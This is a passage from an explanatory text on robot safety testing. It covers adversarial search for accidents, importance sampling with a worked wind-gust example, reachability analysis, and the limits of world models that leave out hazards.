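A program can search for an accident instead of waiting for one to turn up in its rollouts. It can use the cross-entropy method, as planners do to find good actions, but favour the rollouts in which the tool lands closest to the person. Cao and Bansal's filter similarly looks for the worst state consistent with its recent errors.

Finding an accident this way doesn't show how likely it is. The search can also exploit flaws in the simulator, just as a planner can. A search for ways a can could hurt someone would tend to pick out the error that threw a can out of a basket at 22 metres per second. Engineers therefore have to check the accidents the search finds, for instance in a second simulator.

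To estimate how likely a rare accident is, a program can simulate the risky conditions more often than they occur and then correct for the difference, a method called *importance sampling*. Suppose a strong gust blows 1% of the time and one gust in five knocks the tool onto the person, so the chance of an accident is 0.2%. There is an 82% chance that a hundred ordinary rollouts would include no accident. If the program instead simulates a gust in half of its rollouts, about ten of the hundred will end in harm. Because gusts are now 50 times as common as in reality, each of these ten counts as one fiftieth of an accident. Dividing the total by 100 rollouts gives the correct estimate of 0.2%.

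The program needs information beforehand about whether gusts matter and how often they blow. If it assumes they blow 1% of the time but they blow 3% of the time, the danger is three times the estimate. If the tool could also fall in still air because someone is hammering nearby, the program has halved the number of still-air rollouts that might show this.

Reachability analysis computes the states from which the robot can still avoid harm, whatever the task policy proposes. Like a program that lists every coarse future, it does not rely on sampling, but an exact calculation is practical only for small problems. Nakamura and colleagues could compute the exact answer on a grid for their simulated car, whose state consists of three numbers, two for position and one for direction. Their world model's latent state has 544 numbers. With a hundred values for each number, the car's grid has a million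 cells, while a grid for the latent state would have more cells than there are atoms in the observable universe. The learned V that replaces the grid is an approximation, so it lacks the guarantee of the exact calculation.

### Hazards that are not in the model

All these methods rely on a supplied model, and a hazard missing from that model can't appear in any rollout, however the program chooses or weights its cases. Winfield's robot could protect others from the hole only because the researchers had told it where the hole was.

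A simulation may leave out a fact about the robot itself. *URoboSim* (Neumann, Koralewski and Beetz, 2020) describes a robot that learned in a simple simulator where to stand to take a carton of milk from a fridge door. The simulator gave the robot the position of every object, so the robot could grasp milk that was outside its camera's view. As a safety measure, the real robot must see an object again before grasping it, and it couldn't see the milk from the learned spot, so the plan failed completely. When the researchers repeated the training in a simulator that included the camera, the robot learned to stand facing the carton, and the plan worked in reality.

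People can add hazards they have thought of. While the robot is in use, a user can give the filter in *AnySafe* (2025) a picture of an outcome to avoid. The world model must still predict which actions lead to that outcome, and that prediction failed in the M&M's example.

For hazards that nobody has thought of, the best available warning is a mismatch between prediction and observation. The mismatch shows that the model is missing something, but not what, and it has to come before the harm to be useful. In Cao and Bansal's slippery-road example, it came in time because the car sped up well before it reached the obstacle. A badly balanced tool may not move until it falls, so the mismatch may come too late.
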